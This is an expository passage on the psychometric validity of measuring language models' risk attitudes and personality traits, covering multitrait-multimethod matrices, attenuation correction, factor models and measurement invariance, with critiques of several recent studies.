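Even if a price list ranks models reliably, it may be ranking them on something other than risk attitude, such as a habit of choosing the first option. To rule out such explanations, researchers need to measure risk attitude with other methods and to measure other attributes as well.

### The multitrait–multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking convergent and discriminant validity together. The researcher measures several attributes in the same subjects, each by several methods, and puts all the correlations into one table, the multitrait–multimethod matrix. Two scores in the table can have three kinds of relationship:

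- Same attribute, different methods. These are the convergent correlations.
- Different attributes, same method. These show how much scores have in common because of the method.
- Different attributes, different methods. These show how much scores have in common for any other reason, such as the size of the model.

A convergent correlation counts as evidence for an attribute if it is clearly above zero, higher than the correlations between scores that share neither attribute nor method, and higher than the correlations between different attributes measured by the same method. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the attributes to correlate with each other in much the same pattern whatever the methods.

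The comparison with same-method correlations is the hardest test to pass. Scores for two different traits from one questionnaire share a response scale, a style of wording and the subject's answering habits. Two measures of risk attitude that use entirely different methods share none of these, but they must still correlate more strongly than the two questionnaire scores do.

### An invented example

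Suppose a researcher tests 40 models for risk attitude, readiness to refuse requests, and tendency to agree with whatever the prompt suggests. The researcher measures each attribute with a price list, a questionnaire and a card game. The price list for refusal offers rising payments for a task the model may decline, and the one for agreement offers rising payments for contradicting a user. In the card game, the refusal score is how often the model turns down a partner's request to peek at hidden cards, and the agreement score is how often it follows the partner's bad tips. Higher risk scores mean more caution.

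All the numbers are invented. The diagonal gives each measure's reliability.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Price list, caution | (0.85) | | | | | | | | |
| 2 Price list, refusal | 0.61 | (0.86) | | | | | | | |
| 3 Price list, agreement | 0.58 | 0.60 | (0.84) | | | | | | |
| 4 Questionnaire, caution | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.24 | (0.88) | | | | | |
| 5 Questionnaire, refusal | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.62 | (0.87) | | | | |
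| 6 Questionnaire, agreement | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.60 | (0.86) | | | |
| 7 Card game, caution | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.24 | (0.82) | | |
| 8 Card game, refusal | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.59 | (0.83) | |
| 9 Card game, agreement | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.58 | (0.81) |

A researcher interested only in risk attitude would look at three of these correlations: 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. They are close to the usual 0.5 rule of thumb and much higher than the correlations between most measures of human risk preference. With 40 models, each is clearly above zero. They are about twice as high as the correlations between scores that share neither attribute nor method, which lie between 0.23 and 0.27.

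The correlations between different traits measured by the same method undermine this result. On the price list, caution correlates at 0.61 with refusal and 0.58 with agreement. So a model's caution on the price list predicts its refusals on the price list better than it predicts its caution on the questionnaire. The other two methods have the same problem.

Comparing the average correlations gives a rough idea of what the scores have in common. Scores that share neither attribute nor method correlate at about 0.25. Sharing an attribute adds 0.25, and sharing a method adds 0.35. Risk attitude does affect these scores, but the method affects them more. Averaging each attribute over the three methods only partly solves this problem. The averaged caution and refusal scores would still correlate at 0.56 because both averages contain the same three method effects.

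The gap between 0.52 and 0.61 could easily be chance in a sample of 40. Establishing a single gap of that size would take about 400 models. What makes the example convincing is that none of the nine convergent correlations reaches even the lowest of the nine same-method ones. (Confirmatory factor models, which the next section covers, test the whole pattern at once.)

The result also depends on which attributes the researcher includes. Risk attitude would probably look distinct from a fondness for poetry, but this would be weak evidence of discriminant validity because nobody suspects that price lists measure such a fondness. Tendency to agree is a better choice, because Lin lists trained-in agreeableness among the causes of inflated correlations between questionnaire items. Refusal is a harder case, since cautious models may really refuse more often. But a real link between risk attitude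 and refusal would also appear across methods, and in the example the cross-method correlation is only about 0.25. Lin also warns that convergent and discriminant correlations can shift with the prompt, response format and temperature, so a matrix from a single set-up is not enough.

### Correcting for noise

Noise lowers every correlation in the matrix, and it lowers those between unreliable measures most. The correction for attenuation, already applied roughly to the human averages, estimates what the correlation would be without it:

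corrected r = r / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If a price list has a reliability of 0.80 and a card game 0.45, and their scores correlate at 0.36, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.36 / √(0.80 × 0.45) = 0.60. Without the correction, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the two methods measure mostly different things.

The correction for attenuation can mislead when reliabilities are low. With reliabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, it multiplies every correlation by about seven. An observed 0.10 becomes 0.71, and an observed 0.15 becomes 1.06, which is impossible for a correlation. It multiplies sampling error by the same factor. With 24 independent models, the 95% confidence interval around an observed 0.10 runs from −0.32 to 0.48, and correcting both ends gives −2.2 to 3.4.

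For language models, the correction for attenuation also depends on which reliability is used. Suppose the price list and the card game each have a retest reliability of 0.95 but a parallel-forms reliability of 0.60, because models react to wording. An observed correlation of 0.36 is then corrected to 0.38 using retest reliability and to 0.60 using parallel-forms reliability. The smaller correction is right for a claim about those exact prompts, and the larger one for a claim about an attitude that persists across wordings. At temperature 0, retest reliability may be almost 1, so correcting with it changes almost nothing, however sensitive the models are to wording.

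The correction can't remove method effects, because they are not random noise. In the invented matrix, it raises the correlation between caution on the price list and caution on the questionnaire from 0.52 to 0.60. But it also raises the correlation between caution and refusal on the price list from 0.61 to 0.71, so the comparison still fails. When the noise comes from sampling, running each model more times is better than correcting the correlations.

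### Two questionnaires and 1,250 personas

Serapio-García and colleagues applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to the personality scores of 18 language models. They used two questionnaires for the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), one with 300 items and one with 44. Each model answered both questionnaires under the 1,250 combinations of biography and instructions described earlier, and the researchers computed correlations across those combinations separately for each model.

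Serapio-García and colleagues measured convergent validity by averaging the five correlations between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait. For discriminant validity, they calculated how far these correlations exceeded those between different traits, ignoring signs, and required an average difference of at least 0.40, which five models reached.

| Model | Same trait | Difference from other traits |
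|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's results show why convergent validity isn't enough. Its two scores for each trait, such as extraversion, agree almost as well as those of the models that passed. But its scores for different traits also correlate at about 0.56 on average, 0.28 below the average for scores of the same trait, so some of the agreement must come from something other than the individual traits. Even GPT-4o's scores for different traits correlate at about 0.42.

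The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Llama 2-Chat 70B missed it by 0.01, even though each of its five convergent correlations was the highest in its row and column of the matrix, which is closer to Campbell and Fiske's own rule. The six base models, which had no instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), failed much more clearly, with no convergent correlation above 0.05.

These results validate the profiles that the researchers prompted but not differences between models, because the analysis never compares GPT-4o's own scores with Mixtral's. Serapio-García and colleagues call the personality "synthetic" and limit their claim to some models under specific prompting configurations. They suggest that the abilities that help a model follow instructions and understand language also help it imitate human traits.

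The two questionnaires also use very similar methods. Both present short descriptions and ask for a rating, and Serapio-García and colleagues scored both from the probabilities of the possible answers. A model that tends to give high ratings would do so on both.

### Personas that describe themselves and then act

In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used methods that differ more. Four models played 75 well-known people and fictional characters. Each persona rated itself on 18 questionnaire items, chose what to do in 30 everyday situations, and wrote free answers to 18 questions about its behaviour. The choices had fixed scores, while another language model scored the free answers. All three methods measured the same six characteristics, including assertiveness, productiveness and creative imagination.

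Zhang and colleagues described the personas in five ways, from a bare name to an explicit list of traits. Five descriptions, four models, six characteristics and three pairs of methods gave 360 tests. The convergent correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of them. It exceeded the correlations between different characteristics measured by different methods in 79% of tests, and those between different characteristics measured by the same method in 71%. All three conditions held in 68%.

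The failures were concentrated in a few characteristics. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test. For creative imagination, the personas' self-ratings correlated with their scenario choices at 0.67, which would have looked acceptable on its own, but this correlation exceeded the same-method correlations in only 18% of its tests. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with personas based on anonymous conversations from two public datasets, 75% and 63% of tests met all three conditions.

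This is a good template for a study of risk attitude, which could use a questionnaire, fixed choices and free behaviour instead of rating scales alone. But the subjects are again personas, and when the prompt lists a character's traits, the model only has to apply the same list three times. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a bias in the model playing the persona could contribute to the agreement, because one model produces all three sets of answers.

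### Six models fly, triage and invest

Claims about models' own risk attitudes have to be tested on models. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave three tasks to six models and 100 people. In the first, the subject steers a drone through a grid with walls and hidden wind. In the second, it watches a simulated patient's vital signs and assigns a level of urgency. In the third, it sees the recent prices of three assets and divides money among them.

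Subjects also rated the danger in each task from 0 to 100. Sun and colleagues wanted to separate how risky a situation looks to the subject from what the subject does about it, because a model that underestimates a danger is different from one that accepts it. They sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from most cautious (1) to boldest (5), and fitted a curve that predicts the category from the danger rating. A model's risk attitude is its average predicted category over the whole range of ratings. If two models give the same danger rating, the one with the higher score should usually act more boldly.

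Most models were consistent within a task. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar danger ratings, it made the same decision 99.7% of the time on average across the three tasks. xAI's Grok 4 did so 80.3% of the time on average, and only 66% of the time in the triage task. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max made consistent decisions, but its danger ratings for identical drone conditions had a standard deviation of about half their mean.

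Sun and colleagues then ranked the models from the most cautious (1) to the boldest (6) in each task.

| Rank | Triage and investment (same order) | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 3 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max |
| 5 | Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 |
| 6 | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4 |

The reported concordance is perfect, with a Kendall's W of 1.00 (p = .017). W measures agreement among several rankings and runs from 0 to 1. But this result excludes Grok 4, the one model that breaks the pattern. When all six models are included, the ranks in the table give a W of about 0.62 (p ≈ .10).

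The agreement among the other five is still unlikely to be luck. If the rankings were random, five particular models would come out in the same order in all three tasks about once in 14,400 attempts, and any five of the six would do so at most once in 2,400. So something carries over from triage to investment and, for five models, to the drone task. But one model in six went from the most cautious to the boldest, which matters a lot to anyone who wants to use one task to predict a model's behaviour in another.

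A habit of rating danger high or low might be what carries over across the tasks. Suppose two models make identical decisions in every situation, but one always rates the danger 20 points higher. At any given rating, that model faces a milder situation and therefore acts more boldly, so it gets the higher risk score in all three tasks. The rankings would agree perfectly even though the models behave identically. Sun and colleagues could test this by putting the models in identical situations and checking whether their decisions alone produce the same order.

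The drone task has its own problems, which may explain why Grok 4's rank changed there. Subjects rate the danger only after the flight, when the prompt includes the model's collision count, so bold flying could raise the rating. Sun and colleagues measure the risk decision as the ratio of up-and-down moves to forward moves while the wind is blowing, because they count moving up or down as correcting for drift. But they describe the wind as pushing the drone forwards or backwards along its row. Moving up or down doesn't undo that, and may mostly show how a model gets around walls.

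The ranking by curve position held across tasks, but the ranking by slope did not. The slope shows how strongly decisions respond to a higher danger rating, and Sun and colleagues suggest that it depends partly on how each task defines its categories and how the danger ratings are spread.

Sun and colleagues also describe capability and risk attitude as independent dimensions because models with similar benchmark results differ in their risk scores. This is a claim about discriminant validity, but they don't report a correlation between the two. With only six models, even a sample correlation of exactly zero would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to 0.81, which is too wide to establish independence.

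### Risk at the poker table

Models also differ consistently in poker, which gives them more freedom than a price list. In an experiment from July 2026, frontier models played no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which players can bet all their chips at any time. The researchers measured how often each model voluntarily entered a hand and how readily it raised before the first shared cards appeared. The models ranged from conservative to aggressive, both against copies of themselves and in mixed groups. The gap between the most conservative and the most aggressive model was wider in mixed groups.

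Keeping the same style against new opponents is a demanding form of stability, since a good player has reasons to adapt. But both measures come from the same game, so their agreement can't show that the style extends beyond poker. They also don't separate risk attitude from skill. Folding a weak hand is usually good play, and a model that enters too many hands may be overestimating its cards. The researcher could distinguish the two by asking each model to estimate its chance of winning before it bets, as Sun and colleagues asked for danger ratings, and checking the estimates against the actual odds.

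When the game became riskier or their chips ran low, some models became more cautious in general, some cut back only on certain kinds of risk, and some hardly changed. A model's rank at an ordinary table may therefore change when it is short of chips.

### Fifty models and their "risk personas"

With 50 models, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, can say much more about correlations. They asked each model 100 times to do each of the following:

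- call itself risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving
- rate its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10
- decide how much of $10 to bet on a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake (the Gneezy–Potters task)
- pick one of six even-odds gambles, from a certain 28 to a gamble between 2 and 70 (the Eckel–Grossman task)
- divide money between a share index fund and Treasury bonds, on a scale from 0 to 10

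They conclude that each model has a remarkably stable "risk persona". Part of the evidence is that models mostly kept their ranks when the sums in the last three tasks were multiplied by 10 or 100. The reported R² values of 0.45 to 0.95 correspond to correlations of about 0.67 to 0.97. But this compares each task with the same task at larger sums, so it is closer to evidence of parallel-forms reliability than of convergent validity.

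The evidence across methods comes from regressions that predict the results of the other four methods from the labels models chose for themselves. Models that more often called themselves risk-loving rated themselves as more willing to take risks and bet more in the Gneezy–Potters task, but didn't choose significantly riskier gambles or investments. Models that more often called themselves risk-averse chose safer gambles and investments, but didn't bet significantly less. Ouyang and colleagues correctly note that every significant effect of a label is in the expected direction, which shows some consistency but not how strongly the methods agree.

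The average scores printed for each model allow a more direct check. Across the 50 models, they correlate as follows:

| | Self-rating | Gneezy–Potters | Eckel–Grossman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gneezy–Potters | 0.08 | | |
| Eckel–Grossman | 0.04 | −0.06 | |
| Investment | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The six correlations average about 0.14. Baichuan2-7B-Chat lowers this average a little because it always rates its willingness to take risks as 0 but bets more than most models. Without it, the correlation between self-ratings and Gneezy–Potters bets rises from 0.08 to 0.21, but the average of all six stays below 0.2.

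Sampling noise doesn't explain the poor agreement. The printed standard deviations imply a reliability of about 0.43 for a single Gneezy–Potters answer and about 0.99 for an average of 100 answers, so correcting for attenuation would hardly change that task's correlations. Human risk measures correlate about as weakly on average, but they are very noisy. After Bokern and colleagues corrected for noise, price lists and another paid task correlated at 0.30 to 0.39 among people. Among the 50 models, the two tasks that use gambles correlate at −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.22).

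Some of the smaller models may not have understood the questions. Yi-6B-Chat's bets averaged $7.48 with a standard deviation of $6.46, which is impossible if every bet was between $0 and $10. Mistakes like this can differ from task to task, which would lower the correlations even if each model had a consistent risk attitude. A researcher could exclude models that fail simple comprehension checks and recalculate the correlations.

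Ouyang and colleagues did not run a discriminant test, but one of their results can serve as a rough one. They compared the models' risk rankings with their places on a public safety leaderboard and found that safer models tended to be more risk-averse. The R² was 0.091 for self-ratings and 0.084 for investments, so the correlations were about 0.3. Self-ratings correlated more strongly with leaderboard position than with any of the three tasks meant to measure risk attitude. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the leaderboard may not cover all 50 models. Still, Campbell and Fiske's comparisons are designed to catch this pattern, in which a measure of risk attitude agrees at least as well with a measure of something else as with other measures of risk attitude. A full matrix would also need each of the same methods to measure safety or another such attribute.

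### Changing the attitude on purpose

Researchers can test whether methods measure the same thing by correlating the methods' scores across models. They can also make one model more cautious, which should change every valid measure of its risk attitude in the same direction.

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. Training on all three kinds together made the model more cautious by every method. Its average self-rating fell from 6.28 to 4.05, its bet from $5.65 to $1.05, its Eckel–Grossman choice from 4.50 to 2.00 (where 1 is the safest gamble and 6 the riskiest), and its investment score from 5.84 to 3.49. This agreement is better evidence of convergence than the correlations across models. But training on helpful answers alone lowered the bet and the Eckel–Grossman choice while raising the self-rating and the investment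 score. The results would not have moved in opposite directions if all four methods measured one attitude.

Ouyang and colleagues also told the fine-tuned models what attitude to adopt. These are the average results for the model trained on honest answers:

| Instruction | Self-rating | Investment | Gneezy–Potters bet | Eckel–Grossman choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be risk-loving | 9.87 | 7.30 | $4.01 | 2.00 |
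| Be risk-neutral | 4.95 | 6.56 | $4.10 | 2.00 |
| Be risk-averse | 3.12 | 4.27 | $4.33 | 2.00 |

The self-rating and the investment score change in the instructed direction. The bet changes only slightly, and in the opposite direction. In the Eckel–Grossman task, the model chose the second gamble, option B, in every run.

Ouyang and colleagues interpret such results as a lasting aversion to risk that instructions can't easily override. This interpretation fits the model trained on all three kinds of answers, which bet nothing even when told to be risk-loving. It fits the honest model less well, because its self-ratings and investments changed a great deal. The Eckel–Grossman task can register a change in some models, since the original Mistral model's average choice was 5.37 when told to be risk-loving and 3.01 when told to be risk-averse. The honest model may just have learned to answer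 "B". Shuffling the letters would show whether it prefers the second-safest gamble or the letter "B".

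## Latent-factor models and measurement invariance

If several measures of risk attitude correlate across language models, a common (latent) factor may be the reason. A factor model specifies which correlations that factor should produce, so the data can contradict it.

### One common factor

*Position*, a paper by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) that argues against testing AI with human questionnaires, gives the simplest version:

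X = α + λξ + ε

X is a subject's score on one measure, and ξ is the subject's position on the factor. The intercept α is the expected score when ξ is zero, the loading λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ξ, and ε is error. Each measure has its own intercept, loading and error, but all share ξ.

If the errors are independent and all variables are standardised, the correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for a price list, 0.6 for a questionnaire, 0.5 for a card game and 0.4 for the balloon game. The price list and the questionnaire should correlate at 0.48, and the two games at 0.20. The model has to reproduce six correlations from only four loadings, so it may not fit the data. For instance, the four measures can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within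 the other must give the same result for every split, here 0.096.

Sun and colleagues compare language models' consistency across their drone, triage and investment tasks to the way human personality traits hold across contexts. A common factor could explain why five of the six language models kept the same order, but three tasks can't test that explanation. A one-factor model with three measures estimates three loadings from three correlations, so it nearly always fits.

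A one-factor model can also fit well and explain very little. Ouyang and colleagues collected self-ratings, bets, gambles and investments from 50 models. If the factor is simply the investment score, its loadings on the other three measures are 0.23, 0.31 and 0.22, which predict correlations of 0.07, 0.05 and 0.07 among those three. The observed correlations were 0.08, 0.04 and −0.06, and the differences are within sampling error. Yet the factor accounts for only 5% to 10% of the variance in each of the three measures, so it would be a poor basis for calling a model cautious in general.

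### Domain factors and method factors

A bifactor model, like the one behind the human factor R, adds narrower factors to the general one:

X = α + λG + μD + ε

G is general risk attitude and D is a factor for one domain, such as money or health. If every measure loads 0.4 on G and 0.6 on its domain's D, two financial measures correlate at 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while a financial and a medical measure correlate at 0.16. A model's choices with $1,000 would then predict its choices about a retirement fund fairly well and its choices about a hospital ward much less well. If the loadings on G were zero, the model would have a separate risk attitude for each domain and no general one. Estimating a domain factor requires several measures in that domain, because with only one, the factor can't be distinguished from error.

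Method factors work the same way, except that they represent a way of measuring. In the invented matrix from the previous section, the variance in a price-list score for caution would be 35% due to the method, 25% specific to caution, 25% common to all nine measures and 15% error. The other scores would divide the same way. The common part could reflect almost anything, including the size of the model.

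Researchers test such models with confirmatory factor analysis. They decide in advance which loadings are zero, estimate the others, and compare the correlations the model implies with the observed ones. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be at least 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be at most 0.06.

### High consistency from a tendency to agree

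Answering habits can behave like a method factor. Meyer and colleagues model an answer as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait and b is the subject's bias towards one end of the scale. The sign k is +1 for an ordinary item, such as "I enjoy taking risks", and −1 for a reverse-worded one, such as "I prefer to play it safe". On a scale from 1 to 5, a model with a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1 will answer 4 to both. It looks risk-seeking on a questionnaire made up of the first kind of item and risk-averse on one made up of the second.

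Such a bias can also produce high internal consistency. If the trait has a variance of 0.1 across models, the bias 0.9 and the error 1, any two items worded in the same direction correlate at (0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.5. For ten such items, Cronbach's α, the usual measure of internal consistency, is 0.91, although the trait accounts for only a tenth of the variance the items share. If five of the items are instead worded in reverse, and their scores flipped so that a high score always means more risk taking, items worded in opposite directions correlate at (0.1 − 0.9) / 2 = −0.4. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is then zero, and so is α.

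Meyer and colleagues found almost this pattern in 56 models. On the Big Five inventory, models that gave higher ratings to ordinary items also gave higher ratings to reverse-worded ones, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.81. In people, the correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82, as expected if people respond to what the items mean. Across 29 instruments, 24 from Frey and colleagues' risk battery, α was 0.85 to 0.96 where few or no items were reversed. It was around zero or below where about half were reversed, with a low of −0.52 on one behavioural task. In a gambling task, the equivalent of a reverse-worded item is a problem in which the labels of the risky and safe options are swapped.

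Every DOSPERT item describes something risky, so none are reverse-worded. The reliability of about 0.97 calculated earlier from Zeng and colleagues' data could therefore partly reflect a consistent tendency to give high or low ratings regardless of content.

Bias can dominate the differences between models partly because the models' trait scores are so similar. But the biases were also large in absolute terms, averaging 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for models with public weights, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Bias was greater on the risk instruments than on the personality ones. The proprietary models answered the risk instruments without reasoning first, so a model that works through each gamble might show less bias.

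Reverse-worded items don't reveal every unwanted influence on a model's answers. A model trained to sound prudent will reject "I enjoy taking risks" and accept "I prefer to play it safe", just as a cautious model would.

### What a human scoring key assumes

The scoring key for a human questionnaire uses intercepts and loadings estimated from people to turn answers into a position on a factor, so it works for language models only if their intercepts and loadings are the same. This condition is called measurement invariance. Under the strict definition that Sühr, Dorner and colleagues take from William Meredith, subjects with the same position on the factor must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

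Measurement invariance has weaker forms, each adding a requirement to the one before. People's ratings of the DOSPERT's sky-diving item might, hypothetically, follow 3 + 1.2ξ, with the average person at ξ = 0.

- Configural invariance requires the same items to depend on the same factors. It fails if models' sky-diving ratings mainly reflect whether they are willing to answer as if they had a body.
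- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. If the loading is 0.3 for models, a rating one point higher means a difference of 3.3 on the factor, compared with 0.8 for people.
- Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. If the intercept is 2 for models, a model with an exactly average risk attitude gives a rating of 2, and the human key places it 0.83 below average.

Comparing the averages of two groups requires scalar invariance. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) establishes it for a questionnaire before comparing students by gender and field of study. Researchers usually test for it by fitting the factor model to both groups at once, then constraining first the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) uses common limits for this test, under which the CFI may fall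 by at most 0.010 and the RMSEA may rise by at most 0.015.

Similar average scores cannot replace this test. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out that human averages on a five-point personality scale are often near the middle. A model that gives the same answer to every item also averages in the middle when half the items are reverse-scored, so it can look human.

Some researchers think strict invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses an index of human values that is not invariant across countries and whose creator, Welzel, rejects the requirement. Failing the strictest test is therefore not unique to language models. How much invariance a risk study needs depends on its claim. Using a questionnaire to claim that a model is more cautious than the average person requires scalar invariance between people and models. Ranking models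 requires it only among the models, but that can fail too, for example if some of them refuse to answer as if they had a body.

### Tests of personality questionnaires

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of these assumptions. It covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are all now obsolete.

In their first experiment, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave the models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire without a persona. They flipped the scores of the reverse-worded items, then subtracted the average of these flipped scores from the average score on the ordinary items. A consistent respondent should get about 0, and one that strongly agrees with everything gets 4. The average for about a million people was close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, which is extremely unusual for a person. GPT-4 scored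 0.6, higher than 89% of people but not significantly different from them.

The test of factor structure used a second questionnaire, the 60-item BFI-2, which each model answered as 100 different personas. In people's answers, the items form five clear groups, with reverse-worded items loading in the opposite direction. None of the three models' answers showed these groups, although GPT-4's separated ordinary from reverse-worded items to a limited extent.

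The full five-factor model had a CFI of at most 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.36 for GPT-3.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2. The human benchmark, from the first questionnaire, was only 0.71, so some of the misfit is ordinary for personality questionnaires. But human answers to the BFI-2 fit acceptably, or nearly so, once the factor model includes subscales and a factor for the tendency to agree. That version could not be estimated for the language models. Llama 2's answers nevertheless had an average α of 0.94 when it could see its earlier answers. The language models had already failed at the configural step, so there was no point in testing whether the loadings were equal.

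Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) reached a similar conclusion without personas in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*. They gave 365 people a six-factor personality questionnaire and a scale of dark traits, such as sadistic cruelty, and gave both to each of three GPT models about 400 times at varying temperatures. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out a factor analysis. On the personality questionnaire, the expected factor structure fit the human data moderately well (CFI 0.75), but fitting it to the GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 data produced no usable solution. When they let the data determine the factors, the first factor for both GPT models consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items.

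Total scores would not have revealed the problem in GPT-4, because its honesty scores correlated negatively with its dark-trait scores (about −0.2), as they do in people. In GPT-3.5 the correlation was about +0.4, so it tended to describe itself as more cruel in runs where it also described itself as more honest.

These results are weaker evidence against traits than they seem. Each set of about 400 answers came from a single model, so factor analysis would find no trait factor if that model's personality were fixed. Similarly, a fixed risk attitude produces no correlation across one model's settings. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis treats a model as a population and that nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual. Their findings are still evidence against interpreting variation between runs as variation in personality.

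Newer models are better at simulating people, though not uniformly. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) finds that "is talkative" and the reverse-worded "is reserved" are both grouped under extraversion in simulations by each of four models, with the same grouping in every resample of the data. This is roughly what configural invariance requires, but it does not show whether loadings or intercepts are equal. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compares real with simulated respondents on a different, four-factor questionnaire. The configural model just missed an acceptable fit, with a CFI of 0.894 and an RMSEA of 0.099, and the stricter models fit progressively worse. Both results concern simulated people, so even full invariance would not establish that the language model has the traits it portrays.

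### Factors that belong to the models

Models that lack the human factor structure could still have one of their own. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and summarised each questionnaire in one score based on the models' own answers. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in these scores, and questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty each correlated with it at more than 0.9. Models at one end of this component tend to claim experiences such as bodily sensations and distress, while those at the other end give more socially desirable answers.

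The same research group later split this component into two factors in the self-description study covered in an earlier section, which used separately worded versions and an eight-month retest. Factor A corresponds to the scale of things that developers tend to train models to deny, such as distress, and factor B to the scale of things that models may claim, such as warmth. Plisiecki and colleagues found correlations between versions of 0.84 within a scale and 0.27 across scales, which is good evidence that the two factors are more than reactions to particular sentences. The planned structure appeared in all three versions, but less clearly for B, as only 54% of its items in the third version loaded on the intended factor.

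They then tested 206 models with public weights, including 67 pairs of a base model and the same model after further training as an assistant. B rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change in A was only 0.04, and its direction varied between developers. Among assistants, larger models scored lower on A (correlation of −0.42), while among base models size made little difference.

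A two-factor model fit this larger sample better than a one-factor model, but it still did not fit well (CFI 0.90, RMSEA 0.10). The two latent factors correlated at 0.83, which Plisiecki and colleagues attribute to answering habits. Controlling for a four-item measure of the tendency to agree reduced the correlation between the observed scores from 0.36 to 0.03. In base language models, the two factors did not separate at all.

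Plisiecki and colleagues also tested invariance between base and trained models, and rejected equal loadings. The loadings differed mostly in A, so they treat the rise in B as a valid comparison. But comparing averages also requires equal intercepts, and their evidence for B concerns its loadings. In addition, software forced base models to pick a number on the scale, whereas most trained models answered freely in a chat format. This change in format could explain some of the 0.20 rise. The consistency across 62 pairs doesn't rule that out, because the format changed in nearly every pair.

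The study establishes that models can differ from each other in a structured and repeatable way when they describe themselves, even if human traits are the wrong categories, but not that the descriptions are true. The quarter of models with the lowest A scores endorsed distress items at 0.19 when answering as themselves and at 0.47 when simulating a person, so their scores largely reflect what they are willing to say about themselves. Neither scale measures risk attitude. An item about wanting power is risky for an assistant to endorse, but endorsing it doesn't show whether the model would take a gamble. A risk factor would need its own items and gambles, and the same evidence from separately worded versions.

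### Few models and many items

Factor analysis was developed for samples of hundreds or thousands of people, whereas studies of language models' risk attitudes have used between six and about fifty models, many of them related. Contreras analysed 240 items with 25 models, which gives 28,680 correlations between items. Even if the 25 models were independent, unrelated items would often show a correlation of 0.2 or more in either direction, so some items will cluster by chance. Twenty-five models can also differ in at most 24 independent ways, so standard confirmatory methods can't analyse the 240 item averages directly.

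Contreras instead entered repeated runs as separate rows, weighted so that each model counted once. The fit of the five-factor solution was poor, with a CFI of 0.528 in the strict version and 0.646 in a more flexible one. Contreras calls this typical of broad personality-style factors and relies on replication instead: if a factor is real, its loadings should look the same in another half of the data. The usual index is Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares two sets of loadings x and y:

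φ = Σxy / √(Σx² Σy²)

A value of 1 means the same pattern, and 0.95 or more usually counts as equivalent. All five factors reached at least 0.957.

Splitting the models is a harder test of replication than splitting each model's runs. Contreras compared the first 15 runs of each model with the other 15, so both halves contained the same 25 models, and an accidental cluster among them would appear in both. When Plisiecki and colleagues randomly divided the 50 models of the earlier study in two, the average congruence was 0.77 for the first component, 0.48 for the second and 0.21 for the third. They kept two components, partly because the second replicated better across two ways of prompting all 50 models. Contreras also left out one developer at a time, which changes the set of models, but only slightly.

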